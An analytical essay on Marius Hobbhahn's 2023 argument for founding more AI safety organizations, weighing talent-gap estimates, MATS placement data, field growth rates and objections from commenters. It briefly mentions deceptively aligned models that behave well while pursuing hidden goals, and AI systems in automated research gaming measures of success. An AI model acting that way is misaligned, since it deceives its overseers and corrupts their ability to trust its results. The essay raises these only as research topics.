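# Marius Hobbhahn's "There should be more AI safety orgs" and the debate over what limits the field's growth

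## The 2023 post and the surplus of applicants it described

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to reduce the risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. The field was very small in 2023. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) assumed that between 100 and 500 people worked full time on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Hobbhahn argued that many more people could do this work if someone employed them, and that the employers would mostly have to be new organizations. Hobbhahn published the post on 21 September 2023 on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where much of the field debated strategy, and grantmakers replied in the comments.

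The assumption about the field's size was roughly right. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that the field had 400 full-time equivalents (part-time workers count as fractions) in 2022, including 300 in technical research. He estimated 1,100 for 2025, including 600 in technical research.

Hobbhahn had been both an applicant and an employer in AI safety. In a follow-up that November, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), Hobbhahn describes applying to several safety organizations in 2022 while doing a PhD in machine learning, reaching the final stage more than once, and never getting an offer. Hobbhahn then founded Apollo Research, which runs experiments on AI models to look for deceptive alignment. According to Hobbhahn, nobody else was doing exactly this work. A deceptively aligned model behaves well while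 pursuing goals other than the ones its developers think it has.

Newcomers at the time usually started in a training program. The best known was MATS, then called SERI MATS, which pairs them with an experienced researcher for a few months. Others, such as ARENA, taught engineering skills. The next step was a job on a safety team at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a job at one of a few nonprofits, or a small grant to work alone. Funding had also tightened after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. Hobbhahn lists the collapse among the likely reasons the field had so few places.

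The argument runs as follows:

1. Far more people are able to contribute to AI safety than the field has paid places for.
2. Existing organizations do not grow fast enough to take them in.
3. A new organization that fails costs little, since many of its staff would otherwise not have worked on the problem at all.
4. Funders have money for new organizations and would probably back reasonable ones.

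Conclusion: more people should found AI safety organizations, and funders and established researchers should make it easier for them.

An AI safety organization here means a group that employs people full time to reduce risks from advanced AI. Hobbhahn mostly means research groups outside the big AI companies, but would also welcome more training programs.

Hobbhahn attaches some large caveats. The post opens with an admission of bias, since someone who has just started an organization will obviously believe there was a gap to fill. Hobbhahn also accepts that founding is normally the wrong choice, because building an organization is hard and risky, while joining an existing one brings mentorship. The case depends on 2023 not being a normal time, and even then Hobbhahn nearly always advises people already inside an organization to stay. The heading over the fourth premise is "The funding exists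 (maybe?)", and funders discussed that doubt within the week.

### A gap of 2x to 20x

The other premises depend on the first. If the field has no surplus of capable people, a new organization mostly takes its staff from existing ones.

Hobbhahn first cites a hiring round that Apollo had open at the time. Its applicants alone could probably have staffed a handful of new organizations. Many of them could have worked at Google or Meta, or already did. Since Apollo was new and had no track record, Hobbhahn expected better-known groups to be turning away even stronger people.

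Hobbhahn guesses that the talent-to-capacity gap is between 2x and 20x, meaning that there are 2 to 20 times as many people able to contribute as there are paid places for them. The 2x figure includes people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being employed, and the 20x figure includes those who could do so within half a year with decent mentorship. At these ratios, between 50% and 95% of capable people go without a place.

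Seven observations stand behind the estimate:

- applicants to Apollo who looked able to make a meaningful contribution within three months
- people whom MATS turned down although they could probably have contributed
- people whom MLAB and REMIX, two training programs of the nonprofit Redwood Research, turned down although Hobbhahn thought they met the bar
- candidates whom Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood and others rejected, and whom somebody should clearly have hired
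- MATS graduates who seemed employable and struggled to find full-time work
- well-qualified people in other machine learning jobs who wanted to switch and found no opening
- conversations with people who were hiring and had to reject good candidates for lack of money or mentors

Hobbhahn gives no figures for any of these. He says that he has no solid methodology and that giving numbers would reveal confidential information, and he asks someone else to do a proper estimate. So 2x to 20x is one well-placed person's intuition, based on hiring data that outsiders cannot check.

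Another problem is that four of the seven observations concern rejections, which count applications rather than people, and one person can receive several. Hobbhahn's follow-up describes his shortlist of five or six organizations in 2022, with a 5 to 20 percent chance of an offer at each, and advises others to apply to several places too. If everyone applies to six places, even a field with no surplus of applicants will produce many rejections. The same problem affects a report from Denis, a commenter on the EA Forum copy of the post, that people on an AI safety course had heard of more than 100 applicants for a single role, and in some cases more than 500.

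It is also unclear what counts as a place. If Hobbhahn means every paid position in the field, 20 times McAleese's 400 workers gives a pool of 8,000 capable people. If he means openings in a given year, and there were, say, 100, the pool is 2,000, which could staff far fewer new organizations.

Individual cases are more convincing than the ratio, at least as evidence that some surplus existed. Hobbhahn thinks that every organization that rejected him in 2022 chose correctly, yet a year later he was running one himself. An employer can pick the best candidate every time and still leave a useful person without a job. A commenter on the LessWrong version, a machine learning engineer who had led a team and spent a year and a half on full-time independent alignment research, had been rejected by many safety organizations. A later edit to the comment reports that the post led to a good position.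 But we hear about these people partly because they did well in the end, and we can't use their cases to work out whether the ratio is 2 or 20.

Hobbhahn adds two considerations that would raise the estimate. First, most counts leave out people at technology companies who worry about AI risk and would join a safety organization, but would never quit a job to live on a grant. Second, AI safety organizations could hire people who contributed from day one, while most industries accept that a new employee contributes little for the first few months. Hobbhahn calls this a luxury for the employers and a bad sign for the field. That seems a fair inference, since employers who can skip the training period must have many applicants to choose from.

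### Working alone as an alternative

People without a job could apply for a grant and do research independently, but Hobbhahn considers this a temporary solution for a small subset. He thinks almost nobody with a family or an established career will take the risk, and many people work better in a team. Women also seem less willing than men to do it, which would worsen the field's gender balance, though he flags this as anecdotal. Grants were also hard to get. The Long-Term Future Fund, a small funder that supported many independent researchers, was short of money and had a high bar, though a later update to the post says this may have eased.

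The subset was not so small, at least among MATS graduates. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, the same people Hobbhahn was writing about, and 29% of respondents were doing independent alignment research. After a four-month extension of the program in 2024, 33% of respondents were doing so.

Few of them seem to have wanted to do independent research, however. Sixteen scholars from that extension answered a survey about their plans as it ended, and almost all aimed to join an existing safety organization. Most of those considering independent research worried about its stability. One respondent to the alumni survey had tried short-term grants and now found them too stressful to continue. On this evidence, about a third of the graduates seem to have been doing independent research while they waited for jobs at organizations. That option did not help the mid-career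 engineers who were unwilling to do independent research at all.

### High salaries and an undefined bar

A reader on LessWrong asked why some of the advertised salaries were so high if the pool of talent was so large. In an ordinary labor market, a surplus of suitable workers lowers pay. Another commenter, who had machine learning experience, offered to take a pay cut to enter the field.

The post doesn't answer this directly, but readers can piece together two explanations. The first is that safety organizations compete with Google, Meta and the big AI labs for the same people, so outside offers set salaries even when many others would work for less. The second, which fits Hobbhahn's argument less well, is that organizations may pay a lot because the particular people they want are scarce, and the other applicants don't meet that need. Both explanations can be true, but if the second is,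 the surplus consists only of people below employers' actual hiring bar.

In the EA Forum comments, Thomas Kwa argued that the field was short of money. Two well-known safety nonprofits had frozen or nearly frozen hiring, and fewer than half of the scholars in one MATS round had received funding for independent research. Vaidehi Agarwalla replied that it was unclear what the bar for independent research should be. Agarwalla said such research is very hard for junior people to do well, so it might be fine that some scholars went unfunded. Agarwalla added that an organization's inability to hire also proved little until someone showed that its work crossed some threshold of impact. Kwa conceded the first point but answered the second by saying that the two nonprofits had each published several impressive papers.

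Agarwalla was talking about funding, but the objection also applies to Hobbhahn's rejected applicants. We can't judge how much it matters that an organization turned down someone who could have contributed unless we know how much they would have contributed, and compared with what. Hobbhahn explains what the two ends of the range mean, which is more than most people in the debate did. But "could meaningfully contribute" is still one person's judgment, and according to the follow-up, hiring managers were mostly choosing well. Some readers would go further and say only the very best researchers matter, a view Hobbhahn rejects.

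### What happened to MATS graduates

Hobbhahn offered one test that others could run. He wrote that in a healthy field, at least half of all MATS scholars would find a job immediately after the program, and that in September 2023 the field was not "even close" to that.

In the 2024 alumni survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or on control, meaning methods for keeping untrusted AI systems in check. That seems to put the figure right at the mark, but respondents answered months or years after finishing, so the survey does not measure immediate hiring. It also reached only 46% of alumni, so it confirms such work for under a quarter of everyone who had been through the program.

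The closest thing to a direct test is MATS's retrospective on the 2024 extension, though only 18 people responded. About five months after the extension ended, 61% of them worked full time on AI safety, 22% did some safety-related work, and 17% (three people) had found no employment. A separate breakdown by type of position puts 33% in independent research and 22% in PhD programs. The retrospective gives two figures for jobs at established organizations, 6% in one place and about 17% in another, both well below half. Most scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to and did. MATS attributed the three cases without employment partly to its own weak career support and partly to the gap between open positions and interested researchers, which is Hobbhahn's first premise.

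The later figures look much better. MATS first announced that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security and that 10% had co-founded companies or organizations in the field. Its website has since put the share working in the field at 75% for alumni from before 2026. That group includes more recent alumni, who have had less time to find work, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the job market got worse. Neither figure shows how long alumni took to find work. Graduates can also delay their job search, because MATS now offers a funded extension of 6 to 12 months and has recently accepted roughly 80% of those who apply for it.

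So most graduates of MATS, the field's most prestigious program, end up working in the field. This weakens the idea that talent is permanently wasted, at least for this group, but we still don't know what happens to the much larger number of applicants MATS rejects.

### Many juniors, few seniors

That number has been growing. In 2025, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argued that the field needs more founders. He reported that applications to be a MATS fellow were growing 1.8x a year and applications to be a mentor 2.2x, while the number of researchers MATS had placed in the field was growing only 1.25x. If those rates held for three years, the number of fellowship applications per placed researcher would roughly triple.

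This does not show that Hobbhahn's gap tripled, because applications to a program rise when it becomes famous, and MATS encourages people to reapply. An analysis of the MATS selection process counts about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for the summer 2026 round, or 18 applicants per place. Screening left about 600 for mentors to consider, or five per place, which happens to fall within the 2x to 20x range. But the 600 were the top-ranked applicants rather than everyone who met a fixed standard, and they were applying for fellowships, not jobs.

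The most useful later evidence on talent comes from Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews about three years of published material on hiring in the field and considers different types of role separately. Technical research has a strong supply of junior people. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone, about twice McAleese's estimate of the size of the whole field a year earlier, and many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The field is short of senior researchers, above all people who can manage and mentor others.

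| Type of role | Zurek's picture in spring 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Technical research | Many juniors; too few seniors who can mentor |
| Policy and governance | Thin evidence; some signs of demand for people with both technical and policy skills, and for experienced political operators |
| Operations and field-building | Hard to fill; senior operations staff especially scarce |
| Leaders and founders | Anecdotes of scarcity, no solid data |

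Field-building here means work that enlarges or strengthens the field itself, such as running training programs. The operations row counts against Hobbhahn's 2023 claim that plenty of good operations people were looking to get into AI safety. Zurek reports that openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Employers typically have to choose between junior applicants who care about the mission and senior applicants who do not.

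Zurek finds that many fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies and still admit fewer people than they have room for. The rejected applicants may not be good enough, but Zurek thinks it more likely that reviewers miss good people, because they have thousands of applications and little time for each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. If that is right, Hobbhahn's impression that there were good people among the rejected was probably correct, and new organizations are only one of several remedies, with better screening a less expensive one. Zurek acknowledges having spent only four months in the field when writing the review, taking some figures from unpublished research, and relying heavily on a few sources, especially MATS and Kidd.

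The shortage of seniors bears most directly on the 20x figure, because that figure counts people who would be useful if someone mentored them. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organizations told him that even when money is available, a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality drops, so they hire people who need almost no supervision. The interviews only collected impressions, but they suggest that the 2x and the 20x describe different problems. People who could contribute within a month need a place to work, which a new organization can provide. The rest of the 20x also need a mentor, so a new organization helps them only if it brings or trains mentors. Hobbhahn thinks fairly junior people can quickly learn to mentor.

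The larger group's job prospects may worsen. The organizations in Teichman's interviews expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI systems take over the routine parts of research. Senior engineers already benefit far more from these tools because they notice when the generated code is bad.

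## Founding new organizations or enlarging existing ones

Even if safety organizations were turning away many capable people in 2023, new organizations were not necessarily needed, because the existing ones could have hired more. Hobbhahn's second premise is that they would not grow fast enough. *There should be more AI safety orgs* supports this premise with a short calculation, which Hobbhahn warns is fairly speculative.

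### The growth arithmetic

Hobbhahn supposes that solving alignment is about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which took 130,000 people, or the Apollo program, which took 400,000. The field had 100 to 500 people. To match those projects, it would have had to grow between 260-fold (from 500 to 130,000) and 4,000-fold (from 100 to 400,000), or by 2.4 to 3.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Hobbhahn estimates about three orders of magnitude, and allows for four if alignment is harder than those projects.

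The required growth rate depends on the deadline. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had given a median estimate of about 2040 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Growing a thousandfold in roughly 15 years means growing tenfold every five years, or 58% a year. Hobbhahn expected such AI by 2033 or earlier. He also wanted the first two tenfold increases within three to five years, so that people had time to build expertise and take on research that pays off slowly. He therefore arrived at tenfold growth every two years, or 216% a year.

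The field would have to grow this fast mostly because the growth is meant to come early. If it grew a thousandfold at a constant rate over the ten years to 2033, it would only have to double every year.

Hobbhahn thinks a handful of existing organizations could grow tenfold every four years (78% a year), but that tenfold growth every two years "probably requires more orgs". He doesn't explain why the limit lies between these rates. Such a limit seems plausible for a small nonprofit, but some employers have come close to the faster rate. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, says frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If that refers to staff, the upper figure means tenfold growth in just over two years, though these companies had far more money than any safety group.

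The Manhattan Project is also a loose analogy, because its headcount includes the people who built and ran its enormous plants, and alignment research has no obvious equivalent. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese gives smaller comparisons, which he got from ChatGPT with web search: about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project, and about 2,000 researchers plus 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. He concludes that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. To reach 3,000 people, the 2023 field would have had to grow between 6-fold and 30-fold. That takes three to six years at 78% a year, so on Hobbhahn's assumptions the existing organizations could have reached that target.

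Another commenter replied to McAleese that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. Hobbhahn similarly argues that even if the slower path is enough, the field shouldn't count on existing organizations to achieve it. I find this more convincing than the arithmetic, but it only supports founding some new organizations as insurance.

Some people told Hobbhahn that research done now hardly matters, and that funders should save their money for the period just before advanced AI. He answered that even a funder who wants to spend most of its budget in the final year will need people to fund, and that the field has to train them beforehand.

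### West's objection

Ben West raised the most direct objection within a week, in a comment on the EA Forum copy of *There should be more AI safety orgs*. West guessed that most people who can found an organization could also be middle or senior managers at an existing one and would probably do more good there.

Hobbhahn replied that it depends on three things:

- How much managing the person would get to do. At the pace existing organizations were hiring, a manager probably couldn't build a team as quickly as a founder could.
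- Whether the person has a different research agenda, meaning a connected program of questions and methods, from those of existing organizations. If so, management skills may be hard to use inside one of them.
- How fast the field has to grow. If a handful of organizations with 100 to 500 people in total is enough, Hobbhahn agreed that West's option is probably better.

West questioned the claim about hiring. The standard assumption is that a company's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. An organization of 100 that grows 10% adds ten people, while an organization of five has to triple to add as many. West acknowledged some dispute about the assumption, but knew of no evidence that small companies generally add more people than large ones, and asked why AI safety would be different. The thread contains no answer from Hobbhahn.

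One possible answer is that West's rule describes how organizations grow on average, while a would-be founder needs to know how much faster a particular organization would grow with one more manager. It might grow much faster if it has money and applicants but nobody to supervise new hires. If it is short of money and has frozen or nearly frozen hiring, as Kwa reported of two well-known nonprofits that week, a new manager would have hardly anyone to manage. But this doesn't fully support Hobbhahn's claim, because a new organization needs money too. It grows faster only if funders will pay for it when they won't pay for expansion elsewhere, or if it can find donors that the others can't.

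The point about agendas seems stronger to me. Someone with an unusual idea can't easily pursue it while managing somebody else's project, no matter how fast the employer is hiring. Another commenter, ShayBenMoshe, added that many people live in places with no AI safety organizations and can't or don't want to move.

The disagreement came up again in 2025, when a commenter told Kidd that anyone who simply wants a bigger field should work at Anthropic, DeepMind or the nonprofit FAR, which can absorb plenty of talent. The commenter also thought that enlarging many of these organizations would be quite bad for the world. Kidd replied that a great founder would do at least as much to enlarge the field by starting a research organization or training program as by working at one of them.

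### Why organizations don't just hire

Magdalena Wache used to hold something like West's view. In a comment on the LessWrong version, Wache says existing organizations seemed better placed to grow because they already have management and operations, and because a larger group can collaborate more. But they weren't simply hiring more people, and after talking to some of their staff, Wache concluded that growth is much harder than it looks. Large organizations are harder to manage, take longer to change direction, and don't necessarily save much on operations. Their projects also share a reputation, so one team's mistake can hurt the others.

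Wache sees the same drawbacks in ordinary industry, where companies press people to work long hours instead of hiring more part-time staff. Founding another organization removes only some of these drawbacks. Two groups can change direction independently and don't share a name, but they need two sets of accounts and two managers, and they may duplicate each other's research.

Denis, another EA Forum commenter, proposed a way to expand an existing organization that deals with some of this. An organization of 100 people that wanted to reach 200 within a year would first make sure that the right people stayed on its most important work. It would then assign about 20 others, mostly senior, to work full time on the expansion. They would begin by recruiting 10 to 20 fairly senior people and giving each an experienced mentor. After three to six months, these recruits could mentor the next group.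 The old and new parts would merge only once everyone was confident that this would work. Denis prefers this to founding a new organization because credibility takes years to build, and decision-makers may ignore good work from a group they have never heard of.

However, the plan needs many senior people, whom the field lacks. It also assumes an organization of 100 people, but the technical organizations on McAleese's list average nine, so a fifth of the staff would be about two people.

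A LessWrong commenter wanted new teams to be units inside established organizations, fully under their leadership and with limited access to dangerous information. More independent groups mean more places where such information can leak, and more chances that someone accidentally makes AI more capable. The commenter also mentions the unilateralist's curse: when many groups can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic group may take it even if all the others think it unwise. Subordinate units would reduce these risks, but the parent organization could veto unusual agendas, which are the best reason to found a new organization.

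### University groups

Universities offer another way to employ more people. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn says little about them, although about 75% of AI publications came from the education sector and groups at MIT, Berkeley, New York University and Cambridge already worked on safety. A university already has salaries, offices and a supply of students when a new group starts. The commenter conceded that starting such a group may only be practical for professors.

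Academic groups have since become a substantial part of the field, with roughly 130 of the 604 technical workers McAleese counted in 2025. In a comment on *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, McAleese suspected that academia had grown faster than the new organizations. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was not short of students. But academia lacks computing power, since training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips. The shortage matters more for experiments on the largest models than for theory or for studying small models.

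### How fast the field has grown

McAleese's 2025 analysis lists 67 active technical organizations. It estimates that their number has grown by 24% a year and their full-time-equivalent staff by 21%. For non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, both growth rates are about 30%. The table compares these rates with Hobbhahn's.

| Path | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
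| Hobbhahn's preferred path | 216% | 2 |
| What Hobbhahn thought existing organizations could manage | 78% | 4 |
| Hobbhahn's path to 2040 | 58% | 5 |
| Whole field, from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 | 40% | 6.8 |
| Non-technical organizations and staff | 30% | 8.8 |
| Technical organizations | 24% | 10.7 |
| Technical staff | 21% | 12.1 |

So the field has grown more slowly than even the slowest of Hobbhahn's paths. The 40% figure probably overstates the field's growth, because McAleese included more organizations in 2025 than in 2022. One commenter estimated that the number of researchers working to make AI more capable was growing 30% to 40% a year, faster than the number working on technical safety.

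These rates can't settle the argument between Hobbhahn and West. As McAleese explained to a commenter, the model uses each organization's current headcount for every year since it was founded, so it shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety staff in 2010. The line for staff rises only when a new organization appears and doesn't show growth inside existing ones.

Organizations founded in 2023 or later employ 243 of the 604 technical workers on the list. They include three of the six largest: the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, the evaluation nonprofit METR with 31, and the interpretability company Goodfire with 29. Organizations founded earlier employ 361, compared with McAleese's estimate of 300 for the whole technical field in 2022. If these figures are taken at face value, new organizations added about four times as many people as existing ones, which supports Hobbhahn's argument.

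I wouldn't take McAleese's count at face value, because it probably misses many people at established institutions. He estimated each headcount from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and included only company teams that work full time on safety. He puts Anthropic at 40, Google DeepMind at 30, OpenAI at 15 and Meta at 5. A commenter believed that DeepMind's team had more than 40, and McAleese accepted that he might be undercounting the companies. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She was complaining that there are too few, but a full flight would still hold two or three times the 90 people McAleese counted at these four companies.

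A later figure has the same problem. In May 2026, a commenter on lukeprog's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) extended McAleese's trend and estimated about 1,400 people. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) thought this was too low because the 2025 count had missed company staff and academics.

Another reader noticed that McAleese always revised past years' counts upward, and suggested that the current count might be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that his change of model explained part of the pattern. Even if the true number were double, the technical field would be less than four years ahead of the current estimate, assuming growth of 21% a year. Where the missing people work matters more. If most are at AI companies and universities that existed before 2023, established institutions accounted for much more of the growth than the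 list implies, and West's position looks stronger.

METR has stayed small even though it wants to grow. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider story, METR had 35 staff in August 2026, only four more than McAleese's estimate a year earlier. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wanted the team to be many times larger and said METR could raise the money. It was offering salaries of up to $503,000 but still couldn't find enough suitable people. Founding another evaluation group wouldn't solve the shortage, because it would have to recruit many of the same people.

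### When AI does the research

All of these targets assume that the amount of research depends on the number of people doing it, which may soon stop being true. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn (2025) distinguishes pipeline automation, where AI systems carry out procedures that people designed, from research automation, where they also come up with the ideas. In April 2025 he thought people could already automate many pipelines, such as generating tests of a model's behavior, but he was much more skeptical about automating research. By May 2026, lukeprog was reporting that many employees of frontier AI companies expected full automation of AI research and development within a year or two.

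Hobbhahn expects people to run many thousands of copies of an AI system in parallel once it is about as productive as a top researcher. If each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count directed 120 copies, the field would match the Manhattan Project's headcount without hiring anyone. Human researchers would mostly define projects and judge the results. They might have to choose among thousands of proposals with little time for each, while some of the AI systems tried to game the measures of success.

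For this kind of work, a thousand more junior researchers may help less than a few dozen people with excellent judgment. Headcount still matters for work that AI speeds up less. Hobbhahn's examples include improving physical security, changing an organization's culture, and persuading a company to set aside computing power for safety.

He still wants new organizations, but of a different kind. He imagines a group with $2.5 million to automate one specific safety idea, with $1 million going to staff and $1.5 million to computing power. The group spends the last $400,000 on a series of runs, each twice as large as the one before, to test whether more computing power reliably produces better results. If it does, the funder pays for larger runs. Otherwise the group closes or tries again.

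Commenters on the post also debated whether to found an organization or join one. One thought that people who want to automate safety research should probably first join a safety team at a big lab, because the big labs have frontier models and plenty of computing power. Another, who was raising money for an independent organization, replied that outsiders could get computing power from governments and donors, and that the labs were unlikely to put much effort into automating other groups' research agendas.

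## What inexperienced new organizations can achieve

Many founders of new safety groups would never have run an organization before, so many of the groups would fail. Hobbhahn's third premise in *There should be more AI safety orgs* is that this matters little. Even if more than half failed, he thinks the same people and money might otherwise have produced very little. Many of the staff would have had no other way to contribute to AI safety, and some would have joined teams that make AI more capable. When a group closed, its members could take their new skills to another one.

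Some people told Hobbhahn that new groups might employ people whom the frontier labs' safety teams need. He answered that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI can offer far more money, status, computing power and mentors, so they could probably hire these people away if they wanted them.

Hobbhahn cites Redwood Research, which tried to grow fairly quickly and then shrank, as an organization that was useful despite being a disappointment. He says that even in the worst case, Redwood produced a lot of talented safety researchers. He also values some of its research, such as causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a neural network.

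### What ten small groups would cost

If a funder backed ten groups of five people for a year at $200,000 per person, the middle of the range Hobbhahn suggested for a "starter package", it would spend $10 million. If six groups failed, the funder would have spent $2.5 million for each surviving group, although each group received only $1 million. The $6 million spent on the failed groups would have given 30 people a year of experience.

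Whether that is cheap depends on what else the money could do. For the same amount, existing organizations could employ 50 people, all of whom would still be in working teams at the end of the year, compared with 20 in the surviving new groups. Hobbhahn has to answer that existing organizations can't take in 50 more people, so the third premise depends on the second.

The staff also have alternatives. Most MATS alumni now work in the field, so many of those who struggled to find a job in 2023 would probably have found one eventually. Founders are likely to have the best alternatives. The premise is therefore more convincing for a group's fifth employee than for its founder.

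The $10 million also excludes other people's time. If each group needs half a day a week from a senior researcher, ten groups take up one senior researcher's entire working week. If a grantmaker spends two weeks on each application and funds one in five, choosing the ten groups takes 100 weeks, or about two years of one person's work. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy focused mainly on technical safety grants, commented on the LessWrong version that new organizations often bring complications that academic grants do not, particularly when the founders are young and inexperienced.

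Founders lose research time too. Even after a successful year and a half, Apollo Research (2024) reported that its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising. These losses don't make the experiment a bad one, but "minimal" understates them when senior people are the scarcest input.

### Agendas and mentors

Critics told Hobbhahn that the field was short of good research agendas and people able to lead them, not of organizations. He concedes this is "technically true". But people usually acquire an agenda by spending years in academia or at another organization, and the big labs then hire most of them. If founders must have that experience, few new organizations will appear. Hobbhahn says he knows lots of people who have never led research but could run an agenda for 3 to 10 people, though they would make many mistakes at first.

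He also thinks a new group does not need a great agenda. It can spend a year or so replicating other people's work, extending an existing agenda, or taking on projects that other organizations want to outsource, and its own ideas will come later.

A few months later, a LessWrong commenter made a good criticism of this advice. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that helps people found AI safety organizations, had announced an incubation program on the site, arguing that there were too few such organizations. The commenter supported the program but quoted Hobbhahn's advice and asked where the time was for understanding the problem more deeply and forming new approaches. Replication might be part of that, the commenter wrote, but shouldn't be the reason for doing it.

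The commenter expected new organizations to crowd into popular areas by default, because the skills, jobs and easily explained projects are there. Six months of funding makes this worse, because a group that uses that time to explore a risky idea may have nothing to show for it and cease to exist. The commenter thought two years of guaranteed funding was a more realistic minimum, at least for the people, if not for the organization.

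Hobbhahn recommends that two to five people try working together for half a year and disband if it doesn't go well, which considerably reduces the cost of failure. In the example above, ten such trials cost $5 million, or $1.25 million per surviving group. Supporting all 50 people for two years costs $20 million, or $5 million per surviving group. Failure costs least for groups doing fairly ordinary work, but their success would also add the least.

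In his 2025 case for founders, Kidd disputed that ideas are scarce. He listed several directions that could take in more people, including AI control and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models). He added that if ideas are the bottleneck, funders should fund many projects in the hope of a few big successes. That is reasonable only if some of those projects pursue unusual ideas.

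Hobbhahn agrees with the critics that the shortage of mentors is a huge bottleneck. But he replies that all senior people started out junior, and that many newcomers have already managed people elsewhere or have good research intuitions. Many capable mentors work at big labs, where they have good colleagues, a big salary and little reason to take on many beginners. More organizations would create more places where people can learn to mentor.

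This is probably right over five years, but it helps much less in the first year, because a new group needs advice from its first week and takes some years to produce its first experienced mentors. Such mentors were still scarce three years after Hobbhahn's post.

### Operations staff

Before starting Apollo, Hobbhahn worried that he wouldn't find people to run its operations. He later thought he had been wrong, because good operations people wanted to enter the field. He blamed earlier shortages on employers who had presented operations as whatever work nobody else wanted to do. A small group could also use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that hosts a project and handles its money and some of its administration.

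By 2026, people who run AI safety talent programs were arguing nearly the opposite. They said one of the field's largest gaps was in competent generalists, meaning program managers, chiefs of staff, grantmakers, recruiters and founders. Based on their own experience and reports from other organizations, they said a research opening often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research opening often gets between zero and five. They counted about 20 research fellowships, and only seven for everyone else, with room for around 300 people in 2026.

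The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the 2026 argument separates "hard ops" from "soft ops". Hard ops means finance, law and human resources, which an experienced professional can handle without a background in AI safety. Soft ops means running programs and finding and managing people, which requires a good understanding of the field. Hobbhahn's reply still works for hard ops, much of which a fiscal sponsor can supply, but not for soft ops.

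The people making this argument were launching a residency for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. They based it partly on conversations with around 30 senior leaders. If they are right, the shortage of generalists weakens the third premise more than the shortage of mentors does. They count founders among the generalists who are scarce, so a failed organization would have taken the time of someone with skills that other organizations couldn't find.

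### Groups that speed up AI

A safety organization can also do harm. Hobbhahn mentions OpenAI, which received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and later became one of the biggest developers of advanced AI. He accepts that the risk calls for caution, but thinks most new groups could not follow OpenAI's path, since an organization with less than about $50 million "probably can't train models close to the frontier anyway".

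This still seems true of training, and the threshold is probably much higher now. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, $50 million would cover about ten days' rent on the 100,000 chips used to train a 2025 frontier model.

A group can make AI more capable without training a frontier model, by publishing a technique that the labs adopt or building better agents on top of somebody else's model. Hobbhahn gives agents built for safety tests and new findings in interpretability as examples. He recommends that groups estimate how much their results help safety compared with capabilities, consult trusted outsiders, and hold back some of what they find. He also wants funders to prefer leaders with a record of caring about safety.

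The difficulty is greater for groups that automate research, because an AI system that can do safety research can probably do other AI research as well. According to Catalyze Impact, two of the eleven organizations in the incubator's 2024/25 cohort were building such systems. One founder, Jacques Thibodeau, planned to keep part of the infrastructure private and share it only with vetted researchers and organizations, both to prevent misuse and to stay ahead of competitors. Both reasons favor restricting access here, but they will sometimes conflict, and a $50 million threshold doesn't cover those cases.

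### The best researchers and everyone else

The most radical objection is that a few outstanding people produce nearly all the progress. If those people already have jobs, the field loses little by rejecting everyone else.

Hobbhahn replies that even if few people can contribute, 100 to 500 people is probably still too few, because nobody can reliably tell in advance who the best will be, and the best get more done with a team around them. He also points out that the argument would justify any cutoff, since contributions that follow a power law among 500 people will also follow one among 10,000.

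Suppose researchers' contributions follow a simple power law, so that the chance of a contribution exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α). A smaller α means that the best people stand out more. The expected contribution of the best of n randomly drawn researchers then grows roughly as n^(1/α). With α = 2, making the field ten times as large would make the best researcher's expected contribution about 3.2 times as large (the square root of 10) and the field's total output ten times as large.

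This argument assumes that employers choose people at random. If they have already picked the best people, the next thousand will be worse than the first, and the gain will be smaller. Employers certainly make mistakes, so their choices fall somewhere between random and perfect. His power-law reply refutes the idea that the field already happens to be the right size, but it doesn't establish how much the next researcher would add.

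A related worry is that fast growth dilutes the quality of the field. An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement for this reason. Kidd wrote in 2025 that he didn't really understand the concern. Training programs and funders can keep their standards high however many people apply, forums can moderate more strictly, and funders can slow growth later by making fewer grants. Average quality might not fall, because most smart people work on something else. Even if it did, he would expect the larger field to have more total impact.

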